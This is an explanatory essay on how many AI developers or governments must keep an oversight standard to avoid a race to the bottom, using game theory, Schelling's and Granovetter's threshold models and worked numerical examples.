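# How Much Participation Is Needed to Prevent a Race to the Bottom on AI Oversight

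## Oversight standards and why rivals weaken them

An AI oversight standard is a rule for how people test, monitor or check AI systems before and during their use. One standard might require a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it. Another might require the developer to keep monitoring the model after release. A standard for a government office might require an official to review an AI system's recommendation to refuse someone a benefit before the refusal takes effect. Some standards are laws or treaty obligations, while others are public promises that a company can withdraw.

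The European Union's AI Act contains binding oversight standards. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report on them (Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). For a separate class of "high-risk" systems, the Act imposes duties that include human oversight and monitoring, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (*Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*). Many of those duties do not apply yet; the EU has postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*EU AI Act Update*, from the law firm Orrick, 2026).

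Keeping an oversight standard can put a company or government at a disadvantage. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for the computing power behind its next model. Governments can fall behind in a similar way if their ministries wait for human review and a rival state's ministries do not. A careful decision is a decision to keep an oversight standard even though dropping it would give an advantage over rivals.

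When enough actors choose to lower their oversight standards, the result can be a race to the bottom, in which each actor lowers its standard because others have or may. All of them end up worse off than if they had all kept their standards. An example with two developers is enough to show how this happens.

### The two-developer case

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to keep or drop a testing standard. The table below shows invented payoffs, with A's first in each cell and B's second. Higher numbers are better.

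| | B keeps the standard | B drops the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the standard** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops the standard** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the standard, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it, because dropping it lets A release first and take some of B's customers. If B drops the standard, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. Dropping the standard is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it gives A more whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both drop the standard and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept it.

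That outcome is an equilibrium because neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Both keeping the standard is not an equilibrium, since either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by dropping it. Game theorists call this arrangement of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

An externality is the effect of one actor's choice on another's payoff. When B drops the standard, B gains 1 and A loses 3, whichever choice A has made. The economist Thomas Schelling described the prisoner's dilemma in these terms in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Each person prefers to do the opposite of what he wants the other to do, and the externality outweighs the private gain. The title refers to ice hockey players who went without helmets. One of them had told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, that he did it because the other players did, and that nobody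 would mind if the league made everyone wear one. People in such a race may welcome a rule that binds them, as long as it also binds their rivals.

### The argument reaches AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing from OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They described a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate". Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Companies that do this can still compete on everything else.

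When one company speeds up by spending less on safety, it improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. This gives the others a reason to cut their safety spending too. At the extreme, companies could cut so much that winning would barely be worth it.

Drug companies do not race each other to the bottom, even though they gain a lot by being early to market. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug makers pay for much of the harm that unsafe products cause. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe and much of the damage might fall on people who never bought it.

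They also stated the condition under which cooperation is rational. Let *p* be the probability, in a company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Let *a* be the company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. The company should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1. Dropping the standard is better by 1 even when the company is certain that its rival will keep it, so trust alone cannot solve the problem and the payoffs have to change. A fine of 2 for dropping the standard would be enough. It would reduce the payoff from dropping the standard from 4 to 2 if the rival keeps it, and from 1 to −1 if the rival drops it too. Keeping the standard would then be the dominant choice.

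The 2019 paper describes several limits of its argument. The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may not be true in AI, since latecomers do better in many markets. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can test a little less or a little more. It also models only a single round of play, which makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, because companies that interact repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against a defector.

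The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an advocacy group's assessment of the main developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger points. This finding does not establish that competition was the cause. Anthropic's own explanation, quoted by Thomas, was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has good reason to blame its rivals.

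Experiments isolate the mechanism better but are less realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated AI race responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is some evidence that rivalry itself, and not just a taste for risk, leads people to cut corners, but it comes from people playing a game and may not apply to company boards.

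### If a disaster would hurt the winner too

Simulated races of this kind can confine the risk of carelessness to the careless company. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-company game in which the unsafe option earns more in every round. Its only drawback is a growing risk that the company choosing it will lose all its winnings when the race ends, which doesn't affect the rival's winnings. A serious AI disaster might harm the rival too, and this is the basis of an important objection to modelling the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

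Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) could start a war between great powers, end in loss of control over the system, or concentrate so much power that the winner's own democracy would not survive. Given these risks, a state would prefer to hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, but to race if it expected its rival to race. They call this a trust dilemma.

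A small change to the table turns one game into the other. Suppose that whenever either developer drops the standard, each faces an expected loss of 2 from a possible disaster. Dropping the standard while the rival keeps it now yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from keeping it too. If the rival drops the standard, keeping it yields −2 and dropping it yields −1. There are now two equilibria: both developers keep the standard, or both drop it. A developer does better by keeping the standard if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one half. In the original table, it did better by dropping the standard whatever it expected its rival to do.

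But if the expected loss from the disaster were below 1, dropping the standard would still be the dominant choice, so a shared danger does not guarantee restraint. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it builds the superintelligence.

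Whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely and how severe the actors think a disaster would be, and on how much they expect to gain by being first. In the formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), low risk leads to racing, high risk to restraint, and intermediate risk to either. The 2019 definition of a collective action problem covers both games, because it depends only on whether defecting benefits each company given what it expects the others to do.

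### Free-riding and undercutting

With more than two actors, some can follow a standard while others stay outside it, and how the outsiders affect the followers becomes important. People often call every outsider a free rider, but that term covers two situations with quite different consequences.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any oneself. Schelling's example is a group of whalers who want a lighthouse. If enough of them share the cost, each contributor gets more from the light than he pays, however many other ships use it for free and even if he resents them. Similarly, a handful of AI developers could jointly fund and publish a better test for dangerous abilities. Other companies could use it for free without making it less useful to the developers that funded it.

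Undercutting means gaining at the direct expense of careful actors by being less careful, which makes them lose more by staying careful. The term is not Schelling's, but his example of whalers also illustrates it. If some whalers agree to limit their catch so that the whales do not run out, those outside the agreement take whales that the members leave. With enough outsiders, the members cannot gain from their restraint, however many of them there are. Similarly, an AI developer can undercut a rival by skipping three months of testing that the rival carries out and signing up the rival's customers.

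The economic term "rivalrous" helps to tell the two apart. A good is rivalrous if enjoying it uses it up, as *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* explains in its summary of de Neufville's work with Seth Baum on cooperation problems in AI (de Neufville, 2021). Whales and customers are rivalrous, unlike a lighthouse's beam or a published test.

The difference matters most when adoption is partial. Under free-riding, a group that covers its own costs can carry on indefinitely while others stay out, but under undercutting it can unravel. Suppose ten developers all keep a standard, and each outsider would cost every careful developer €1 million a month in lost sales. The least patient developer will drop the standard once it loses €1 million a month, the next at €2 million, and so on. If one patient developer leaves for some unrelated reason, the least patient one follows. That raises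 the loss to €2 million, so the next developer leaves too, and this continues until nobody keeps the standard. If the least patient developer had been willing to lose €1.5 million a month, nobody would have followed the first one out.

Growth also affects the two kinds of group differently. Joining the lighthouse group gets cheaper as more people contribute, but each whaler who accepts the limit leaves more whales for those who have not, so the temptation to stay outside can grow as the agreement succeeds.

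Many AI standards probably involve both. If careful developers prevent a scandal that would have turned the public against AI, careless ones also benefit from the public's continued trust, and they may be taking the careful developers' customers at the same time.

### Three answers to "how many are needed?"

The question of how many actors must keep a standard combines three questions whose answers can differ widely. For example, suppose all 30 children in a school class have smartphones. Some parents propose that families take the phones away, mainly because they worry about pupils filming each other being humiliated and sharing the clips.

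With six families taking part, their children have enough company to manage without phones, and the families are better off than when every child had one. Six is the viability threshold, the smallest number of participants who do better by all keeping the standard than if nobody kept it. Schelling called this number *k*. Each family would still find it easier to return its own child's phone, so the arrangement lasts only if something holds them to it.

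Once 15 families take part, the class no longer makes its plans by phone, so a child gains little from having one. Fifteen is the tipping point above which more families want to join and below which members want to leave.

But suppose the clips keep circulating as long as more than three children have phones. Preventing the harm then takes 27 families. This number is the sufficiency threshold, and it depends on how the harm comes about, not on what the participants gain. For AI, the threshold is best expressed as coverage, the share of the relevant activity, such as developing the most advanced models, carried out by actors who keep the standard. A count of signatories can mislead because developers differ greatly in size.

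Ten families that hold each other to the agreement can keep it going, but they won't persuade anyone else to join and won't prevent any clips. A group of 20 will grow on its own. But if five families would never take a phone away, the group will stop growing at 25 and the filming will continue.

The thresholds need not come in this order. As Schelling observed, vaccination provides most of its protection before everyone is vaccinated, and someone surrounded by vaccinated people may be better off unvaccinated. A population can therefore reach sufficiency even if the last people to decide don't want to be vaccinated.

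In the original table for developers A and B, the viability threshold is two, because a developer that is the only one to keep the standard gets 0. There is no tipping point, because each developer gets more by dropping the standard, whatever the other does. The table is not enough to work out the sufficiency threshold, because its numbers measure what the two developers gain, and the harm may fall on other people.

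## The smallest group that gains by keeping a standard

With only two developers, neither gains from restraint unless both exercise it, but among ten or forty, a group can gain from its own restraint even if the rest carry on as before. In a 1973 paper, Schelling studied how large such a group must be for what he called binary choices with externalities. These are either-or decisions that affect other people, such as whether to get vaccinated or to join a group that has agreed to hold back.

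### The many-person prisoner's dilemma

In a two-person game the other player either cooperates or doesn't. In a larger one some may cooperate while others don't, so Schelling had to restate the prisoner's dilemma. His version has four conditions:

1. All the actors face the same two options and the same payoffs.
2. Each has a dominant choice, and it is the same one for everybody.
3. Whichever option an actor takes, it does better the more of the others take the dominated option, meaning the one that pays each of them less.
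4. There is some number *k*, greater than 1, such that *k* or more actors who take the dominated option do better than if everybody had taken the dominant one. Fewer than *k* do not.

For AI oversight, keeping the standard is the dominated option and dropping it is the dominant one. The number *k* is the viability threshold. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, a 2023 survey of research on how AI agents learn to cooperate, calls it the "minimum viable coalition size" and notes that a larger minimum generally makes a dilemma harder to resolve.

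Schelling drew these games as two curves that plot an actor's payoff against the number of others who keep the standard. Both curves rise, because everyone benefits when others keep the standard. The curve for actors who drop the standard starts at zero, which is everyone's payoff when nobody keeps it. The curve for actors who keep the standard starts below zero and never meets the other curve, so an actor always does better by dropping the standard. But at some point the lower curve rises above zero. A group large enough to reach that point is viable, because its members do better than they would if nobody kept the standard.

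Hockey helmets may not have met the second condition. Puck Junk's *Helmet Holdouts* (2019) reports that only about 30 percent of National Hockey League players still went without one in the 1978–79 season. The league later required helmets, but only for players who entered after 1 June 1979. Most players were therefore wearing helmets before the league required anyone to, which is hard to explain if going without one was still each player's best choice whatever the others did. Either their preferences had changed since 1969, or the payoff curves crossed, in which case a practice can spread without a rule once enough people adopt it.

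A rule can also change the payoffs. Schelling observed that someone who chooses to wear a helmet might look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A developer that delays a release for extra tests might look slow to investors if it acts alone, but not if the law requires the delay. Schelling's model leaves out this effect because its payoffs depend only on what people choose.

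### A group of three

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, uses security to illustrate free-riding among AI companies. A company benefits when its competitors improve their security, because this reduces vulnerabilities across the industry, but would rather not pay for improvements itself.

Suppose a standard requires security work that costs each careful developer €5 million a year. Each careful developer's work gives every developer, including itself, a benefit worth €2 million a year. If *m* developers are careful, each of them gets €(2*m* − 5) million a year and each careless one gets €2*m* million. If nobody is careful, everyone gets 0.

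A single careful developer gets −3, two get −1 each, and three get 1 each, so *k* is 3. The total number of developers does not appear in the calculation, so three are enough in an industry of ten or forty.

Carelessness is still the dominant choice. A developer that becomes careful gives up 5 and receives 2 from its own work, so it loses 3 whatever the others do. When three developers are careful, they get 1 each and everyone else gets 6. If one of the three became careless, it would get 4, and the two that stayed careful would get −1 each.

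Members of a viable group can therefore envy the outsiders and still prefer the group to no group at all. Schelling described them as "resentful of the free riders". They also have little power over the free riders because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, members who stopped contributing to punish outsiders would harm their own interests. Whether members would stay in the group is a separate question.

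If the first three are committed, other developers may have reason to form a second group. Among ten developers, the seven outsiders get 6 each. If three of them become careful together, all six careful developers get 7 each. A third group of three could then raise its members' payoff from 12 to 13. The last developer would get 18 by staying out and 15 by joining, so it stays out.

In Schelling's paper, a group can therefore be too large to attract the rest. If the first group had contained seven developers, the other three would have gained by joining together, since they would get 15 instead of 14. With eight in the group, the other two would already be getting 16, and becoming careful together would reduce that to 15.

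### When the number outside matters

Schelling asked whether the figure that matters is *k* itself, the share *k*/*n* of all *n* actors, or *n* − *k*, the number who stay outside. He answered that it depends on how the actors affect one another.

The figure that matters for the whalers' lighthouse is *k*, and for their catch limit it is *n* − *k*, because enough outsiders can wipe out the members' gains. The share matters for something like emergency equipment on ships, because a ship in trouble depends on what fraction of the other ships carry it.

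Schelling also gave a case in which *k* grows faster than *n*. Suppose a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once, and some owners agree to operate only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must agree, because they will then have 30 vessels out at any moment and the other ten owners will have 10. With 120 owners, all 120 must agree, and with any more the harbour will clog even if every owner agrees.

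Models based only on the share of actors who cooperate leave out this effect of entry. In *Schelling Games, Kuran Dominos and Electoral Coalitions*, Kaminski (2015) makes each payoff depend on the proportion of cooperators. That suits his example, vaccination, because the risk of infection depends on the share of the population that is immune. A model of the harbour would also have to include the number of owners, because 90 percent participation is enough when there are 100 owners but too little when there are 120.

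Now add undercutting to the security example. Suppose each careless developer, having skipped the work, releases its models sooner and takes customers worth 0.4 from every careful one. With *m* careful developers out of *n*, each careful one gets

2*m* − 5 − 0.4(*n* − *m*).

The table compares the largest group that fails to gain with the smallest that succeeds.

| All developers | Careful developers | Benefit from careful work | Cost of own work | Loss to careless rivals | Payoff to each careful developer |
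|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2.8 | −1.8 |
| 10 | **4** | 8 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| 20 | **6** | 12 | 5 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 8 | 16 | 5 | 12.8 | −1.8 |
| 40 | **9** | 18 | 5 | 12.4 | 0.6 |

The viability threshold is now 4 among ten developers, 6 among twenty and 9 among forty. An industry of forty therefore needs more than twice as many careful developers as an industry of ten, even though the share needed falls from 40 percent to 22.5 percent. Judging by share alone would make the larger industry seem easier to organise.

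Carelessness also remains the dominant choice. If *j* of a developer's rivals are careful, it gets 2*j* by being careless and 2(*j* + 1) − 5 − 0.4(*n* − 1 − *j*) by being careful, which is lower by 3 + 0.4(*n* − 1 − *j*). Among ten developers, the gap is 3 if all nine rivals are careful and 6.6 if none are. The gap is wider if careless developers keep the profit from the customers they take. That profit would not change *k*, because *k* compares careful developers' payoff with what they would get if nobody were careful, and in that case there would be no careful developers to take customers from.

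Four careful developers among ten get 0.6 each. If an eleventh developer enters and is careless, they get 0.2 each, and after a twelfth they get −0.2. The group is then no longer viable, even though none of the four has changed its behaviour or its costs. When *m* of *n* developers are careful, they gain from their restraint only if 2.4*m* exceeds 5 + 0.4*n*, so on average the group needs one more careful developer for every six careless entrants. Without undercutting, these entrants would have made no difference to the careful developers.

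### When even full participation does not pay

In the security example, a large enough group always gains because careful work creates a benefit that nobody can take away. If developers compete only over a fixed amount of money, there may be no viability threshold.

The race in *Humans Are More Diverse* has a version for up to five companies that illustrates this. In each round the companies divide a fixed benefit, *b*. An unsafe company takes *s* times as large a share as a safe one, where *s* is greater than 1, and a safe company also pays a cost, *c*. With *m* safe companies out of *N*, each safe one earns

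*b* / (*m* + *s*(*N* − *m*)) − *c*.

Each company earns *b*/*N* in a round if all are unsafe and *b*/*N* − *c* if all are safe, so even unanimous safety lowers everyone's earnings for the round. Safety can still be worthwhile in this game because an unsafe company risks losing its winnings at the end. In a real industry, a safety agreement would likewise need to bring its members some benefit beyond customers won from each other, such as fewer accidents or more public trust.

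In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) described a related problem among firms that agree to produce less so that the price rises. A single firm outside the agreement can expand its output until it has taken the whole gain. Such agreements therefore often need every firm in the market, which lets each firm demand a larger share of the gain in return for joining. Olson contrasted them with groups that lobby for a tax cut, which can succeed without everyone's help because those who don't contribute take nothing from those who do.

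Olson allowed one exception, for an outsider that cannot take every customer because its costs rise steeply as it expands. A careless AI developer that is short of computing power would be limited in a similar way, since it could not serve all its rivals' customers. The loss of 0.4 per rival in the security example assumes such a limit. If one outsider could take every customer, four careful developers out of ten would be far too few.

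### Hidden choices and weaker standards

The analysis so far has assumed that each developer knows how many others are careful. In 1969 the hockey player Don Awrey told *Newsweek* that he was going to start wearing a helmet, and Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he did not wear one. It is much harder to see whether a developer has skipped security work than whether a player is wearing a helmet.

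Secrecy makes it hard to know whether a group has reached *k*, though it doesn't change *k* itself. Suppose five of ten developers promise to be careful. In the undercutting case, they get 3 each if all five keep the promise. If one secretly breaks it, the other four get 0.6 each. If two do, the remaining three get −1.8 each and would have done better with no agreement. A group that cannot check on its members therefore needs more than *k* of them, and how many more depends on how many it expects to cheat. Schelling added that enforcement usually depends on whether others can observe each person's choice or only the total. For example, an industry might see a rise in thefts of AI models and learn that someone has neglected security, but not who.

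The example also treats carefulness as all or nothing. Schelling defended this simplification by pointing out that once a group has adopted its rules, each outsider can only join or stay out. But somebody has to write the rules first, and developers can do more or less than the rules require. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies as choosing how much to invest in safety, with a regulator setting only the minimum.

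When the strictness of the standard can vary, each version has its own *k*. Ignoring undercutting, suppose that each developer that follows a weaker security standard loses 2 instead of 5 and gives every developer, itself included, 1.5 instead of 2. Two developers are now enough, because each gets 3 − 2 = 1. Three developers would each get 2.5 under the weak standard and 1 under the strict one. With six members, they gain equally under either standard, and with more than six they gain more under the strict one. A small group that writes its own rules therefore has a reason to make them weak, even if its members would prefer strict rules in a larger group.

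A weak standard may also lead to a strict one. Schelling described a choice between doing nothing, a half-measure and a full measure, in which hardly anyone would go straight from nothing to the full measure. The half-measure attracts enough people to make the full measure worthwhile, and everyone then moves on to it. This works only if the half-measure's benefits carry over to those who go further. They might not carry over between two incompatible testing regimes, for instance.

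### Developers of different sizes

AI developers are far from identical. Schelling noted that his model can count an actor as two if it is twice as affected by others and affects them twice as much. With other differences, it matters which developers join as well as how many. Suppose, again without undercutting, that half of ten developers pay 5 for security work and the other half pay 9. Three developers that pay 5 make a viable group, but three that pay 9 would get −3 each and would need two more members to gain.

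In one of Schelling's illustrations, the 30 percent of people with the lowest costs can form a viable group by themselves. The group could grow to 90 percent, but the remaining 10 percent would still lose by joining.

Large actors can make the threshold much smaller. Olson argued that one member of a group will provide a shared benefit alone if its own part of the gain is greater than the full cost. In the security example with ten developers, one developer's work is worth 20 to the group and costs 5, so a developer would do it alone if it received more than a quarter of the benefit. Equal developers would each receive a tenth, which is too little. But suppose the market leader received 30 percent, perhaps because it had the most to lose from a scandal that turned the public against AI. It would gain 6 at a cost of 5, whatever its rivals did.

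Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". According to Wikisum, a collection of student notes, the political scientist Russell Hardin defined a privileged group in *Collective Action* (1982) as one where *k* is 1, however many members it has.

Undercutting makes it less likely that the market leader gains by being careful alone. If nine careless rivals each take 0.4 from the leader, its own work must bring it more than 8.6, or 43 percent of the total benefit, compared with 25 percent without undercutting. The true figure would probably be higher, because the leader has more customers to lose.

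A large actor that does go ahead may bear most of the burden. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries pay disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. Once the largest member has provided what it wants, the smaller ones already have more than they would have provided for themselves. The largest member can threaten to stop, but not very credibly, because it would lose more than the smaller ones would.

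Olson also concluded that large groups do worse than small ones, because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit and organising costs more. He supported this partly with research on committees, which is weak evidence about competing companies. In a large bank, for example, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that didn't averaged 14.

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell replied in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that the effect of group size depends on whether the cost of the benefit rises with the number who share it. A bridge costs the same however many people cross it. But if a university department shares computer terminals, a department ten times as large needs ten times as many. A $500 terminal then improves each member's access by only a tenth as much, so fewer people will find it worth buying.

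When the cost is fixed and some people will give more than others, a larger group may need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell considered computer users who want to buy a $125 program and are willing to give $5 each on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy the program. If a few would give much more than the rest, it takes 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups have more people who are unusually generous.

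Security work that protects the whole industry is like the bridge, and a new entrant might be the large developer willing to pay for it. Undercutting is like the terminals, because each careless entrant adds to the burden on careful ones. When an industry has both, an entrant's effect depends on its size and whether it is careful, so we cannot tell from the number of companies whether a larger industry will be harder to organise.

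## When each actor's choice depends on how many others have joined

In the security example, a developer that became careful lost €3 million a year however many of its rivals were careful, because their work protected it whether it joined them or not. This changes if careful developers also get something that outsiders don't. Suppose they share reports of attempted break-ins with each other, and each other member's reports are worth €0.6 million a year. A developer that joins when *x* others have already joined then gains

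−3 + 0.6*x*

million euros a year compared with staying out. With ten developers, the first to join loses 3 and the last gains 2.4. Joining breaks even when five others have joined, so five is the tipping point.

| Members | Outsider's gain from joining | Member's gain from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If the group starts with four members, each gets 4.8 and could get 6 by leaving. Once one leaves, the remaining three get 2.2 each and could get 4 by leaving. The group keeps shrinking until nobody is careful and everyone gets 0. If the group starts with six members, an outsider that joins raises its own payoff from 12 to 12.6. Each new member makes joining more attractive to the next outsider, so the group grows until all ten are careful and get 20.4 each.

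There are therefore two equilibria, one with no careful developers and one with ten. Every developer prefers the second, but none can move the group from the first to the second by changing only its own choice. A group of three is viable in Schelling's sense, but members will leave a group of three, four or five unless something keeps them in it.

A temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect. Suppose one developer joins each year and a government pays every member just enough to cover its loss. The payments total 3 in the first year, then 4.8, 5.4, 4.8 and 3, and stop in the sixth year because the members no longer need them. Without the shared reports, the government would have to pay each careful developer 3 a year indefinitely.

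A tipping point may also be impossible to reach. If each member's reports were worth only 0.3, a developer would need ten others to join just to break even, but in an industry of ten there are only nine others. Undercutting also moves the tipping point. If a developer that joins loses 0.4 to each careless rival, as before, the gain from joining becomes −6.6 + *x*, so seven others must join before the eighth wants to.

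It is unclear how far real AI standards work like this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a laboratory that adopts stricter research rules alone pays for disclosure, documentation and adversarial checks without a reciprocal benefit if its competitors don't adopt them. This suggests that the net gain from joining rises with participation, but doesn't establish that it ever becomes positive. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), states that its protections reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. That claim is about the benefit to society, so a company could agree with it and still lose money by joining.

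### When actors have different thresholds

Identical developers all have the same tipping point. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied what happens when people differ. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does, which is the point at which the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

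His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. These two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The riot ends there, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one deranged troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

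The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*r*) be the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered crowd it stops at 1 percent, because 1 percent have joined and only 1 percent have a threshold that low.

This sensitivity also appears when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds are close together, at most about six people join. When the standard deviation, a measure of their spread, passes roughly 12.2, the number who join jumps to nearly 100, even with the same average. If the thresholds spread out much further, the number falls again, towards 50.

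Average willingness therefore does not predict how many actors will join, and a more willing group can even end up with fewer participants. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. They are all eager to act, but nobody goes first, so nothing happens. Even if a survey found that every AI developer would adopt a standard as soon as one rival did, none of them might ever adopt it.

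The same jump can occur in a group of ten, which is closer than 100 to the number of leading AI developers. In an example from Kaminski, ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Only the person with a threshold of 0 acts. If one of the two thresholds of 2 falls to 1, nine people act. Nine was an equilibrium even before the change, since each of the nine would have stayed if the other eight were already taking part. The lower threshold mattered only because the group started near zero.

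Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly, and this can make a group more predictable. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people sometimes mistakenly act slightly before their threshold is reached or fail to act slightly after it. An occasional early mover can fill a gap between thresholds that would otherwise stop more people from joining. This effect is much stronger in larger groups, so it helps less in an industry with a handful of leading developers.

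Actors also have to know how many others have joined. Granovetter pointed out that people who hide what they are doing can leave others waiting for a number that has already been reached. AI developers often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check, according to Anterola and colleagues. Even when developers publish their policies, the count depends on what qualifies as joining. Anterola and colleagues cite a comparison of twelve such policies, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All twelve had accountability mechanisms, nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight had conditions for halting its development. A developer waiting for nine rivals to join could conclude that enough had joined if it counted deployment conditions, but not if it counted development conditions.

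### When actors leave one after another

The same model can describe how a standard collapses. In Granovetter's basic version nobody leaves after joining, but he noted that departing rioters could set off a "reverse bandwagon". Suppose ten developers with thresholds from 0 to 9 are all careful, and each needs as many careful rivals to stay careful as it needed to join.

If the developer with threshold 9 leaves, the other nine stay, because none of them needs more than eight careful rivals. If the developer with threshold 0 leaves, perhaps because a new owner has other priorities, the one with threshold 9 has only eight careful rivals left and leaves too. The group then unravels completely, like the ten developers that lost sales to outsiders. If the developer with threshold 5 leaves first, the four with higher thresholds follow and five remain.

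So the departure of the most committed developer does the most damage. A group is safer if its members need fewer careful rivals than they have. If none of the ten needed more than six careful rivals, any three could leave without anyone following. Both this group and the fragile one start with ten members, so counting members does not show which is safer.

Anterola and colleagues argue that if one AI company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions for its safeguards, others come under pressure to match it. They note that OpenAI's policy already factors other developers' conduct into its risk assessments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the opponent's previous move was the most robust predictor of a participant's unsafe choice, ahead of the participant's own previous move. But each participant had only one opponent, so the experiment cannot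 show how many careless rivals it takes before a careful company stops being careful.

### Why the first contributions can be the hardest

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, looked at one reason people might wait for others, namely how much each contribution achieves. They used the term "production function" for the relation between total contributions and the resulting shared benefit.

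Returns decelerate when each contribution adds less than the one before. In a middle-class neighbourhood, the first call to city hall might create a 40 percent chance of getting a pothole fixed. The second call raises the chance to 70 percent, the third to 80, and the sixth to only 90. Returns accelerate when each contribution adds more than the one before. In a poor neighbourhood with little political influence, 20 calls might create a 1 percent chance, 40 calls a 10 percent chance, and 60 calls a 90 percent chance, because that many calls worry city hall.

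With decelerating returns, a few people usually contribute and the rest benefit without contributing. With accelerating returns, a group of similar people with modest means tends to do nothing, because the first contributions achieve too little to be worth making. As Oliver and colleagues put it, "nobody rides free because nobody contributes and there is no ride." The group needs a critical mass, a few members with enough interest and resources to make those first contributions. After that, each contribution makes the next more worthwhile.

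If returns are linear, every contribution adds the same amount, so nobody's decision depends on what others have done. The original security example had linear returns. The shared reports created a tipping point because only members received them.

AI standards could have accelerating or decelerating returns. A shared register of AI accidents might reveal no patterns until many developers report to it, which would make its returns accelerate at first. Published tests for dangerous abilities might have decelerating returns, with the first good test providing most of the benefit.

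When each contribution adds less than the one before, the order in which people contribute affects the total. The most interested people tend to go first, which leaves too little to gain for anyone else to join. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, this order reduced total contributions by as much as 20 to 30 percent compared with having the least interested go first. A donor who promises to match other people's gifts avoids the problem by making them give first. A safety-minded AI developer could similarly offer to fund a shared test only if its rivals also paid.

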